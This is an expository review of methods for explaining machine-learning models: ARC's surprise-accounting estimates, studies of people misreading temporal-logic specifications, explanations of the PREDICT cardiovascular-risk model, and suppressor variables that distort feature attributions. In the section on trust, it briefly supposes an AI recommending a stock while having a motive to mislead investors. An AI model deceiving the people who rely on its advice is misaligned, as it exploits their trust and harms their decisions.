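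The surprise is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in the four safe regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network. ARC also wrote a version by hand that subtracts one number from the other and never makes a mistake.

Checking regions one by one doesn't scale, because their number grows exponentially with sequence length. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and its estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling.

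The 432-parameter network has 16 units, and ARC found roles for five of them. One holds approximately the largest number seen before the latest input, and another holds how far the latest input exceeds that maximum. The other three hold similar running maximums, two of which leave out one recent position. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that gets 99% right, more than the trained one.

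A reader would probably find this account convincing, and it seems to be largely true of those five units. ARC still counts the explanation as incomplete, because it doesn't lead to a good estimate of the network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 units have denser connections that ARC couldn't untangle, and the small errors in its approximations build up. ARC has asked other researchers to match sampling on this network and says success would be a major breakthrough. ARC's difficulty with this network is a reason for caution about confident explanations of much larger models. It is also a reason for caution about ARC's own plans, although ARC did this analysis largely by hand and hopes eventually to automate the work.

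### Wide random networks

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks with random weights and several fully connected layers. They estimated the average output over inputs from a normal distribution without running the network.

For example, suppose a single unit adds 3 times one input to 4 times another and then replaces any negative total with zero. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the total has mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The unit's average output is then 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

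After the first layer, the values no longer follow a normal distribution exactly, so the method also keeps track of how they depart from it. It does this with cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and all higher ones are zero for a normal distribution. The method has four steps:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
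2. At each set of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums.
3. At each activation function (the step that replaces negative values with zero, for example), approximate the function by a polynomial and use this to estimate the new cumulants.
4. After the last layer, report the first-order cumulants as the average output.

Including higher-order cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer. For a layer of 256 units, the second-order ones alone form a table of 65,536 numbers, which no one would read as an explanation.

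For networks with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to bring the mean squared error down to about ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to only n/ε². The theorem covers polynomial activation functions and applies when ε² is no larger than about 1/n². The method also beat sampling in experiments with the more common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. These experiments used networks with 256 units per layer and four hidden layers, and the advantage held over computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases the method used less than a hundredth as many operations as sampling.

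The new method did even better on rare events. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a researcher can learn almost nothing from N samples about probabilities well below 1/N. With a similar number of operations, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. It often takes longer to run than sampling because the researchers haven't optimised it for the hardware.

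ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports estimates that compete with sampling on several other random problems, such as what fraction of space lies on the chosen side of many random planes. AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning contests, points out that the methods for networks break down as the number of layers grows. In 2026 the company and ARC launched a public contest to improve these methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

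These are advances in estimation, but they provide little evidence about explanations. A random network has no learned structure to describe, so π is empty. In a trained network, particular higher-order cumulants can become important, and the algorithm would need an explanation that specifies which ones to track. Winer acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of that kind. The results show that an algorithm can beat sampling on random networks, but whether one can do so on networks with learned structure remains open.

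### The case for explanations that people can understand

ARC describes its approach as mechanistic but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'". In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that a good explanation compresses what it explains in a way that helps people understand it. A zip file also compresses data, but it doesn't obviously help anyone understand the data. A complete record of a network's arithmetic on one input is a formal proof of the network's output on that input, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't consider it a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

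They also expect more than correct predictions. They define an explanation as faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the network's internal values at each layer, whereas ARC scores an explanation only by the estimates it makes possible.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's project depends on networks using ideas that people can grasp. They call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligent system within some class of complexity, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. In its weak form, they can understand most of what is important. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on what they call alien concepts, ideas that no translation could make comprehensible to people. They present the principle as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true. They leave the class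 of complexity undefined and ask other researchers to make the principle precise and then prove or refute it. If even the weak form is false, they think researchers in mechanistic interpretability should consider changing direction.

ARC's approach could still work despite that result, because its explanations are meant for an algorithm. ARC also allows an explanation to grow in proportion to the network's size, so a billion-parameter network could have an explanation with a billion entries. By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that an explanation for humans should grow more slowly than the number of parameters and shouldn't grow with the number of inputs at all.

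Ayonrinde and Jaburi's best argument for readable explanations is about trust. If an AI recommends a stock, its past successes are some reason to believe it, but an investor would also want to know what is good about the business, especially if the AI might have a motive to mislead. They compare predictions without reasons to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why.

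An estimate from ARC's algorithm is partly open to this objection. A safety official who learned from the estimate that a model would fail once in a billion uses wouldn't know why. But the official could have good reasons to trust the algorithm, because people wrote it, can read it, and can prove theorems about its accuracy. That could be enough for someone who needs only the failure rate, but not for scientists who want to gain understanding from the model.

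### Is a lookup table an explanation?

Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 names, each paired with one of 16 codes. A table with 1,000 rows predicts all the network's answers. According to ARC, whether the table explains the network depends on whether anything better exists.

If the codes are arbitrary, each correct answer carries log₂(16) = 4 bits of surprise, so the total surprise with no explanation is 4,000 bits. The table moves all 4,000 bits from the behaviour to the explanation and leaves the total unchanged. Since no explanation can do better, ARC would accept the table as good enough. If each code depended on the number of letters in the name, the rule would take far fewer bits to state, and the table would no longer be acceptable. Similarly, a table of the Boolean circuit's outputs would take 256 bits, compared with 23 for ARC's explanation.

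The matching sampling principle is less effective at excluding tables of answers. Choosing a context at random rules out a table only when there are too many contexts to list. With 1,000 contexts and a million parameters, the table would easily fit inside the explanation, and only the undefined word "mechanistic" could exclude it.

By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, the table isn't a good explanation, because it gets longer with every new input. They want to explain how networks generalise to new cases, and a network that has only memorised pairs doesn't generalise. The sentence "it memorised the pairs" would meet their length limit and help a person understand the network, but nobody could use it to predict any of the codes.

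ARC has the better answer for the arbitrary codes. The table contains everything there is to know about how the network answers those 1,000 names, and a shorter account would need structure that isn't there. Where there is structure, both sides reject the table. They would disagree about an explanation that captured the structure of a trained network and beat sampling, but that nobody could read. No one has yet produced such an explanation for a network as large as the 432-parameter model.

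## Whether people can read specifications, and explanations in two layers

ARC's explanations are meant for an algorithm, but people still have to decide which statements about a network are worth proving, so they need to understand them. Many researchers who write specifications in formal logic think people can understand such statements. They call a formula interpretable because it is short, its symbols have exact meanings, and anyone who knows the symbols can translate it into English.

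Researchers have rarely tested whether people can interpret formal specifications. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched a decade of papers on temporal logic, a kind of logic for describing how a system behaves over time. They found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Three cited supporting research from the social sciences, but none of the 25 used that research in its method, and none asked anyone except its authors to read the specifications.

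### Mistakes in reading and writing formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats time as a sequence of states. It adds four main operators to ordinary logic:

- G(x), "always": x holds in every state from now on.
- F(x), "eventually": x holds in at least one state, now or later.
- X(x), "next": x holds in the next state.
- x U y, "until": y holds at some point, and x holds in every state before that.

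In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people misunderstand these operators. They used answers from 90 students to find revealing questions, then put those questions to two more groups of students and to researchers who already knew some LTL. Most of the researchers worked in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check software. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

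| Participants | Wrong when translating formulas into English | Wrong when translating English into formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them, and people have to write them to specify a system. The most common mistake was to leave out an "always". When reading, many students thought that "x until y" could be true even if y never happened.

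One question asked for a formula meaning that a red light comes on in a single state, which may or may not be the first. A typical wrong answer was

F(Red and X(G(not Red)))

This formula says that at some point the light is on and then stays off forever. Suppose the light comes on in the second, fourth and sixth states and never again. The sixth state makes the formula true, although the light came on three times. A correct version is

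(not Red) U (Red and X(G(not Red)))

which also requires the light to be off until the first time it comes on. Two formal methods researchers and 15 students made this kind of mistake, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

The participants had no solver to test their formulas, and all the students attended one university, so error rates in practice may differ. Ambiguous English also caused some of the errors. In the 2021 student group, 18 of the wrong formulas were correct for another reasonable reading of the question. For example, "Blue will turn on" can mean that the blue light is on now or later, or that it is off now and will come on.

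### Judging whether a specification is good enough

Siu and colleagues tested the harder skill of judging whether a specification guarantees the result someone wants. They recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The specifications used signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits to the operators. For example, F with the range [0, 20] means "at some point in the first 20 steps".

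The setting was a game on a grid, in which a blue player had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players that never moved. Each question showed a starting map and a specification that limited how blue could move. Participants chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because blue wins under every plan that obeys it.
- It is invalid, because no plan can obey it.
- It is invalid, because blue can obey it and still lose.

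Each participant did practice questions with feedback, then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. Some cases showed the specification as a formula, some as indented English text and some as a decision tree. Participants earned extra money for correct answers.

The task is hard because people can overlook behavior that a specification allows. Suppose a specification says only that blue must reach the flag's square in the first 20 steps. Someone who pictures blue fetching the flag and walking home will call it valid, but blue could also satisfy it by reaching the flag and staying there, or by running into a red player on the way back.

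Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three answers. But half the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have been right about 50% of the time.

Participants tended to answer "valid". They were usually right about valid specifications, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This habit is dangerous for anyone checking safety rules, because the check is supposed to find failures. Siu and colleagues saw signs of the same bias when they reanalysed some of Greenman and colleagues' data.

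Confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy. Participants were only about a tenth of a standard deviation more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher on average, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

Participants' accuracy didn't differ significantly between formulas, text and trees, although they tended to prefer the text. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the whole problem. Longer and more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder either, but all the specifications tested had only 17 to 49 symbols, so length could still matter for the specifications of real machines.

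*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), from the same laboratory, tested whether people do better if they have to work through examples. Fifty-five people each judged whether ten specifications were valid. In this version of the game, the blue player had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player.

A control group answered "valid" or "invalid" without drawing routes. The other participants had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the specification before answering "valid", or one losing route that obeyed it before answering "invalid". For some of them, a program rejected any route that broke the specification.

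| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Participants averaged 65% overall, compared with 45% in the earlier study, but random guessing would also have scored higher here (50%, compared with 33%) because there were only two possible answers. Participants beat random guessing by 15 points here and by 12 points in the earlier study.

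When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly called it valid were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. This suggests that they understood the rules well enough to follow them but missed the case in which following them leads to a loss. One participant described a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that it might help to train people to look for such cases, or to give them programs that find the cases for them.

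Both studies used an artificial game and participants with little practice, so the percentages don't apply to professional engineers. But readers of other formal claims may well also stop checking once they find a favourable case. An abductive explanation is much shorter than these specifications, but it also makes a claim about every possible input, so a reader who thinks only of ordinary applicants could easily misjudge it.

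### A proof of the wrong statement

Engineers distinguish verification (checking whether a system meets its specification) from validation (checking whether the specification describes what people need), and a proof provides only verification.

Suppose a designer wants a warning light that comes on exactly once, writes the wrong formula above, and builds a light that comes on three times. A solver will correctly prove that the light satisfies the formula. Greenman and colleagues point out that no counterexample appears when the system and the formula are wrong in the same way. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors".

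The same thing can happen with a lending model. A bank could prove that its model never gives different decisions to two applicants who differ only in ethnicity, even though the model uses postal codes that closely track ethnicity. The statement would be true, but anyone who took it as proof of fairness would be mistaken.

This is a serious problem for the specification test, but it doesn't favour the intuition test. In these experiments, people's judgment was unreliable, and their confidence barely indicated when they were wrong. With an exact statement, a program can at least work out which cases the statement allows, so that people can look at those cases and object.

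*STL Debugger*, a tool of this kind, shows users examples of what a formula means. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes how its authors used the tool while writing formulas for dangerous traffic situations and found it useful, even though they had a background in logic. But this is only their own experience, and drawing examples didn't clearly help the participants in Hurley and colleagues' study. A program could do better if it looked for the awkward cases that people overlook.

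People can also avoid formulas altogether. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a person labels example sequences of events as acceptable or unacceptable and, when able, answers questions in ordinary language. Each label rules out every candidate formula that conflicts with it, so a program can narrow down millions of candidates. If the program showed the light's designer a sequence with three flashes, the designer would reject it, which would eliminate the wrong formula. Judging one sequence is much easier than judging everything a formula allows. But the person still has to label the sequences correctly, and the right formula has to be among the candidates.

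### Choosing the kind of explanation first

Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, propose that users specify what kind of explanation they want before anyone designs a tool to produce it. They build on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's theory that an explanation answers a question of the form "why this and not that?", and that context determines which kinds of reason count as an answer. For example, a chemist might want a reason based on a molecule's structure, and a court might want arguments for and against a conclusion.

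Their example concerns networks that classify graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. A molecule, for example, is a graph with atoms as points and bonds as lines. A standard tool explains the classification by picking out a small part of the graph. But the label may depend on the graph's radius, the smallest number of steps within which some point can reach every other point. A small part can't show this, because the radius depends on all the points.

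A scientist interested in the radius could ask instead for a tree that connects every point to the centre. Naik and Turán show one for a graph with 10 points, 15 lines and a radius of two. Anyone can check it by following the branches to confirm that each point is at most two steps from the centre.

The tree proves something about the graph but not necessarily about the network. Every graph with a radius of two contains such a tree, whether or not the network uses the radius, so a scientist who asks for this kind of explanation could get a convincing one from a network that works differently. To check that the network uses the radius, someone would also have to change the radius while keeping other properties fixed and see whether the output changes. Naik and Turán acknowledge that they haven't yet tested how robust the explanations are when the label doesn't depend on the radius alone.

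They expect their approach to work best in science, medicine and forensics, where users already have a rough idea of what an explanation should look like. They associate "intuitability" with the explanations people expect in social settings. They also say that users will "by definition" understand the form of explanation they specify. Greenman and colleagues' results count against this, because researchers who already knew LTL still misread it and made mistakes writing it.

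### A plain claim with evidence attached

Merry and colleagues propose a way for people to use exact evidence without having to read it. They split an explanation into a hypothesis, which is a plain claim about what part of the model does, and evidence that the claim is true. In their medical analogy, a patient can understand that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by suppressing a raised heart rate, and a pharmacologist can check the trials behind that claim. Each claim has to be verifiable, in their sense that the intended audience accepts some method as adequate for settling it. Three further definitions complete the proposal:

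- An *annotation* consists of a part of the model, a plain claim about what that part does, and the evidence for the claim.
- An explanation has full *structural coverage* if its annotations cover every part of the model.
- It has full *compositional coverage* if, wherever parts combine, a further annotation explains how.

Merry and colleagues call a model inherently explainable if someone can give valid annotations with both kinds of coverage, up to and including one for the whole model. They present this as a sufficient condition, so a model that fails it might still be explainable.

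To measure structural coverage, they draw the model as a graph in which each node is an input or a calculation and the arrows show where results go. Suppose an input feeds two intermediate nodes, which both feed the output. An annotation of only the first path covers the first intermediate node and the output. It doesn't cover the second intermediate node, and it doesn't cover the input, because the input also feeds the second path. Coverage is therefore 2/4, or 50%.

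Their example of an annotation concerns a part of a model that calculates

f(age) = β₁(age − 50)² + β₀

The plain claim is "This subgraph creates a U-shaped risk curve with minimum at age 50", and the evidence is a short derivation. The slope of the curve is 2β₁(age − 50), which is zero at age 50. If β₁ is positive, the curve falls before 50 and rises afterwards. If β₁ is negative, the curve peaks at 50 and the claim is false.

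This example also shows why composition needs its own annotation. Suppose β₁ is 0.001 and another part of the model adds 0.04 for each year of age. The slope of the total is 0.002(age − 50) + 0.04, which is zero at age 30. The annotation is still true of its own part, but a reader who concluded from it that the model's predicted risk falls until age 50 would be wrong by 20 years.

Merry and colleagues use composition to explain why a very large linear model can be hard to explain. With 10,000 features, each one's contribution is easy to state, and "All 10,000 features combine additively" is a true account of how they fit together, but it tells most people very little. The model would be explainable if the features fell into meaningful groups, though they may not.

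Their argument about densely connected neural networks is weaker. They calculate that a network with only 37 nodes has about 10¹⁰¹ possible sets of connections and conclude that finding the meaningful ones is intractable. That doesn't follow, because a good method doesn't have to try them all. Hadad and colleagues used verified searches to find circuits in much larger networks without listing every candidate, although other circuits might have worked just as well.

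### A heart-risk model explained in full

Merry and colleagues applied their framework to PREDICT, a model that about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers fitted separate versions for women and men, using data from 401,752 patients aged 30 to 74. The model uses 12 predictors, including age, smoking, blood pressure, ethnicity and medication, and three interaction terms, which let one predictor change the effect of another.

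The model adds up the predictors' contributions to get a total, η, and then calculates

risk = 1 − S^exp(η)

For women, S is 0.9832. A woman with average age, blood pressure and cholesterol, and in the reference group for everything else, has η = 0 and a risk of 1.7%. If she smoked, exp(η) would be 1.86 and her risk would be 1 − 0.9832^1.86, or about 3.1%.

The explanation has 12 annotations for the predictors, four for groups of predictors (demographics, biomarkers, behaviour and other conditions, and treatment), and one for the whole model. According to the annotation for age, for example, each extra year raises risk by about 7% to 8%, and diabetes and blood pressure modify this effect. The evidence is the model's coefficient for age, which is 0.0756 for women and 0.0676 for men. Exponentiating these gives exp(0.0756) = 1.078 and exp(0.0676) = 1.070.

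The warning about diabetes is necessary because the interaction term reduces the coefficient to 0.0533 for a woman with diabetes and average blood pressure, so each year adds only about 5.5%.

### Gaps between the claim and the evidence

Several other plain claims in the PREDICT explanation don't match their evidence.

| Plain claim | What the stated evidence gives |
|---|---|
| Ex-smokers have 15–25% higher risk than people who never smoked | 9% higher for women, 8% for men |
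| At age 40, diabetes multiplies risk by about 2.0 | About 2.5 for women, 2.2 for men |
| At age 70, diabetes multiplies risk by about 1.4 | About 1.3 for women, 1.2 for men |
| All the demographic coefficients are statistically significant | Family history is not significant for women |

Merry and colleagues also make a mistake in combining the parts. One of the model's interaction terms weakens the effect of high blood pressure in patients who take drugs for it. They include this term in the contributions of both blood pressure and medication, and then claim that the groups' contributions add up to the total. Adding them up would count the term twice. For a woman on these drugs whose blood pressure is 20 points above average, the result would be about 8% below the model's estimate.

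Other claims go further than any coefficient could support. Patients on blood pressure drugs have a higher predicted risk, and the plain claim is that this reflects "confounding by indication", meaning doctors prescribe the drugs to people who are already at higher risk. This is very probably right, but the only evidence supplied is the coefficient, which would look the same if the drugs themselves did harm. Merry and colleagues say their evidence has to show only that a claim is true of the model, but this claim is about patients and doctors.

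Their framework has no separate step for comparing the wording of a claim with its evidence. They drafted the PREDICT explanation with Perplexity, an AI search tool, refined it for about two hours, and report that they then checked every claim by hand. The paper still has a blank where the number of hours spent on this check should be. They rightly argue that the origin of an explanation doesn't matter if people verify it, but their check missed errors that a reader can find with a calculator.

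The framework does make those errors easy to find, because it puts each claim next to its evidence. A reader given only prose about ex-smokers and diabetes would have had nothing to check it against. A program could prevent most of the numerical errors by calculating the figures in the plain claims directly from the coefficients. It would help less with a word like "reflecting", where a person has to ask what else could have produced the same coefficient. Developers could also give readers only the plain claims and ask them to predict how the model's output changes, which would reveal claims that mislead even though each sentence is defensible.

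### Acceptance by the audience

The definition of verifiability requires the audience to accept the method, but not the claim itself. If doctors agree beforehand that a derivation settles where a curve has its minimum, its answer stands even if it surprises them, so intuition influences the choice of test but not the result.

Merry and colleagues don't keep to this distinction. They describe the readers of their paper as verifiers, and argue that if readers accept the PREDICT explanation as valid, this is empirical evidence that the framework works. But readers can accept a claim because it sounds right. It is equally plausible that ex-smokers have a 15% to 25% higher risk or an 8% to 9% higher risk, so readers can't tell from plausibility which figure the model uses.

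The definition also works poorly when the audience can't assess the method. A patient who accepts a clinical trial as adequate evidence is mostly trusting the people who understand trials. It would be better to require acceptance from people who can find fault with the evidence, and to judge the plain claim separately by whether patients understand it correctly.

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as "provably correct" information that "measurably contributes" to a particular group's understanding of something, in a given context and for a given goal. The definition does not include acceptance. In the paper's running example, a smart coffee machine fails to make a drink, and an app later tells the user that the machine was being cleaned. This message counts as an explanation only if it follows from provably correct models of the machine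 and its surroundings and measurably helps the user understand what happened.

This standard is more demanding than Merry and colleagues', because it requires both a proof and a test on people. PREDICT's explanation wouldn't yet meet it, because even with the errors corrected, someone would still have to measure whether readers understood it. The formulas in Siu and colleagues' experiment are exact, but most participants couldn't use them reliably, so a proof stated in such a formula might not count as an explanation for them.

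Leue and colleagues don't say how to measure understanding, and they illustrate their requirements with two invented traffic scenarios instead of an experiment. The choice of measure matters because a confidence rating would have missed most of the errors that Siu and colleagues found by scoring answers.

They also concede that a model of a system's surroundings can't be completely correct, because it has to simplify them. The designers of a coffee machine can at least write down how the machine itself works and derive the message from that. For a large neural network, solvers can so far prove only narrow claims. A developer who followed the definition strictly could explain very little of what such a network does. To explain more, the developer would have to accept claims that have passed tests but haven't been proved.

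## What scientific use requires

Scientists mostly work with claims that have passed tests but remain unproved. The test a claim needs depends on whether scientists want to learn about a model or about the world. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) calls these aims "model understanding" and "phenomenon understanding".

Oh writes f for the true relation in nature, h* for the model's approximation of it, and p* for a simplified explanation of the model. Researchers can study the model by comparing p* with h*, which requires only the model and some inputs. To study nature, they have to compare p* with f, which requires new measurements or experiments because nobody has f in a form they can compute. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, makes much the same distinction between understanding "of" a model and understanding "with" one. For example, the pneumonia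 model's finding about asthma was true of the model but misleading about patients.

### A feature that only cancels noise

An explanation can mislead readers about the world even when the model is perfect. Haufe and colleagues give a small example in the April 2026 version of their paper. A model predicts a target from two features. Feature 2 is independent of the target, and feature 1 equals the target minus feature 2. The best linear model adds the two features, because this cancels feature 2 and leaves the target. If the target is 1 and feature 2 is 3, feature 1 is −2 and the output is −2 + 3 = 1.

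Feature 2 is a suppressor variable. On its own it carries no information about the target, but it helps the model by removing noise from feature 1. Haufe and colleagues think such variables are common in real data. For example, a disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model would still use age to correct the reading.

To compare the results of different methods on the example, suppose the target is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and feature 2 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4.

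| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (change in output per unit of the feature) | 1 | 1 |
| Interventional Shapley value for this input | −2 | 3 |
| Pixel flipping (rise in mean squared error without the feature) | 5 | 4 |
| Permutation importance (rise in mean squared error after shuffling the feature's values) | 10 | 8 |
| Partial dependence plot (slope of the average output) | 1 | 1 |
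| Pattern (covariance between the feature and the output) | 1 | 0 |

All but the last method mark feature 2 as important. The Shapley values are especially awkward because they make the feature that contains the signal seem to count against the output, and the feature without it seem to account for all of the output.

These numbers are all correct for the model. If someone edits the record so that feature 2 is 4 instead of 3, the output rises from 1 to 2. But if feature 2 rose to 4 in the world, feature 1 would fall to −3, and neither the output nor the target would change. A deletion test can't reveal this problem, because the model's error does jump when feature 2 is missing. A proof can't reveal it either. If the model predicts "yes" whenever its output is positive, a solver will correctly find that neither feature alone guarantees a "yes", so the abductive explanation has to include feature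 2.

### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for methods that people want to use for discovery, for checking data, or for choosing what to change in the world. They call it the statistical association property:

if a method marks feature xⱼ as important, then xⱼ and the target y are not independent

Their list of methods that lack the property includes the first five in the table, LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations, and two methods that trace an output back through a network's layers (layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition). Whether Shapley values have the property can depend on which version someone uses. Much of the list comes from *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023), which derives formulas for a similar problem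 in which the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. The weight on the suppressor there is proportional to −c × s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise. As s₁/s₂ grows, the weight on the suppressor, which has no association with the target, can become arbitrarily large compared with the weight on the feature that does.

The Pattern method gives the suppressor a score of zero in both problems because it relates each feature separately to the model's output. In simulations, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that several other methods, including Anchors, also failed to dismiss suppressors. It cautions that how much suppressors distort explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may differ a lot between fields.

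Choosing a simple model doesn't help. The model in the example has only two weights, both equal to 1, but the same weights would suit a different problem in which each feature supplied its own piece of evidence. The two cases differ in how the features vary together in the data, which can't be read from the formula. Haufe and colleagues report the same problem for generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. They also point out that a model with few non-zero weights may still have one of them on a suppressor.

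The property also has a drawback. Suppose two features are each 1 or −1 at random and the target is their product. Given either feature alone, the target is equally likely to be 1 or −1, yet the two together determine it. A method with the property would have to ignore both. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use a product like this to argue that scoring features one at a time is not enough, though they give the features the values 0 and 1, for which the example doesn't work. The drawback matters for one use that Haufe and colleagues themselves hope explanations will have, which is finding diseases that depend on an interaction among several unknown genes. If none of the genes had any effect alone, a method with the property would miss them all. Such interactions are probably rare, but the requirement is better suited to finding single causes than combinations.

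### Breakfast and diabetes

Martin and Haufe's main example shows what it takes to read an explanation correctly. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. In their simplified model,

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

Diabetes is 1 for 15% of patients and 0 for the rest, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Suppose a patient's reading is 135. After a breakfast with 100 units of carbohydrate, the expected reading is 125 for a healthy patient and 165 for a diabetic one, so the probability of diabetes is about 0.3%. After a breakfast with 20 units, the expected readings are 93 and 133, so the probability of diabetes given the same reading is 99.9%.

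A good model therefore has to lower its estimate as breakfast gets bigger, and ordinary Shapley values correctly show this. Someone who read them as facts about diabetes would conclude that a large breakfast protects against the disease.

Martin and Haufe change the calculation to treat the other features as set by intervention instead of observed. The ordinary score depends partly on how much breakfast matters among patients whose glucose happens to be 135. Their version instead uses how much breakfast would matter if someone had set every patient's glucose to 135. Glucose would then no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing about breakfast would reveal nothing about diabetes, and breakfast's score is exactly zero.

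To calculate this, someone has to know that breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose and that neither affects the other. Data alone generally can't establish such causal relationships. These ones are well known, but a researcher looking for unknown causes doesn't have the diagram yet and hopes the explanation will help to draw it. For that researcher, an attribution can only suggest where to look. *Feature salience* (2026) makes a similar point about watermarks on images. A high score on the watermark might mean that the model uses it as a shortcut to the label, or only that the model is removing an unwanted disturbance, and the score doesn't show which.

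Measuring the correlation between the feature and the target directly in the data would expose the suppressor in either example. Determining whether a feature that passes this check causes the target usually takes an experiment.

### Why scientific claims have to be able to fail

Expert intuition is a poor way to judge discoveries because it tends to reject findings the experts didn't expect. Haufe and colleagues warn that researchers may also accept findings they should reject. A suppressor's role in the data is stable, so a method may mark it as important in study after study, until researchers believe it matters and adjust their theories to fit.

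Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, cite the philosopher J. D. Trout's argument that the feeling of having understood something owes a lot to hindsight and overconfidence, and is not a good sign that an explanation is good.

In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) distinguish between verifying that a model has learned a concept physicists already had in mind and discovering a concept nobody had in mind. They consider verification usually easy. Intuition is of some use there because it supplies the candidate concepts, but in discovery there are no candidates to compare with. People can still test a claim such as "patients with this feature have the disease more often" against data even if they find it absurd, which is the main reason for wanting claims in this form.

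### Why a true claim is not enough

Wetzel and colleagues take the primary goal of science to be understanding the world, and they define interpretable machine learning as translating what a machine has learned into terms that people can understand. On this view, a result that is certain but that nobody can follow only partly achieves what science aims for. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified a 17-million-line proof of a famous conjecture about prime numbers one day after its release, so mathematicians could be sure of the result long before anyone could have understood why it holds.

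Philosophers of science have given "understanding" a fairly exact meaning, so requiring it need not mean judging explanations by taste. Beisbart and Räz describe the view of Henk de Regt, for whom understanding a theory includes being able to anticipate its consequences without working through the full derivation. Someone who understands the glucose equation, for example, can see at once that if every patient fasted before the test, the breakfast question would become useless and the threshold for diabetes should come down. A large table of correct predictions, all for patients who had eaten, would not be enough to work this out.

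Understanding, defined this way, is an ability that other people can test by asking for predictions and checking them. The simulatability experiments tested predictions about models. Testing a scientist's understanding would also require predictions about nature.

De Regt and Dennis Dieks also hold that understanding has to rest on intelligible means. A doctor might use an opaque model to find out whether a tumour is cancerous without anyone learning more about tumours. Emily Sullivan disagrees. According to Beisbart and Räz, she argues that understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence about how the model relates to the world, and not by ignorance of how the model works. A scientist can rely on a program that computes factorials without knowing how the programmer wrote it. Similarly, a network that identifies melanoma could improve people's understanding of the disease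 if enough independent evidence connected what the network had learned to melanoma itself.

Sullivan seems right that scientists don't need to follow every step of a model's computation. But accurate predictions alone can't establish the link between the model and the phenomenon being studied. In Haufe and colleagues' example, the model is never wrong, yet a reader could still form a false belief about feature 2. Scientists need evidence for the particular claim they take from the model.

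Räz and the NIST report both describe a tension between how accurate an explanation is and how easy it is to grasp. A complete history of a model's output, including all the training data and every training step, would be accurate but far too long for anyone to grasp. Räz adds that in science the relevant community decides what counts as graspable, which is less arbitrary than leaving it to each reader, although a community can be wrong.

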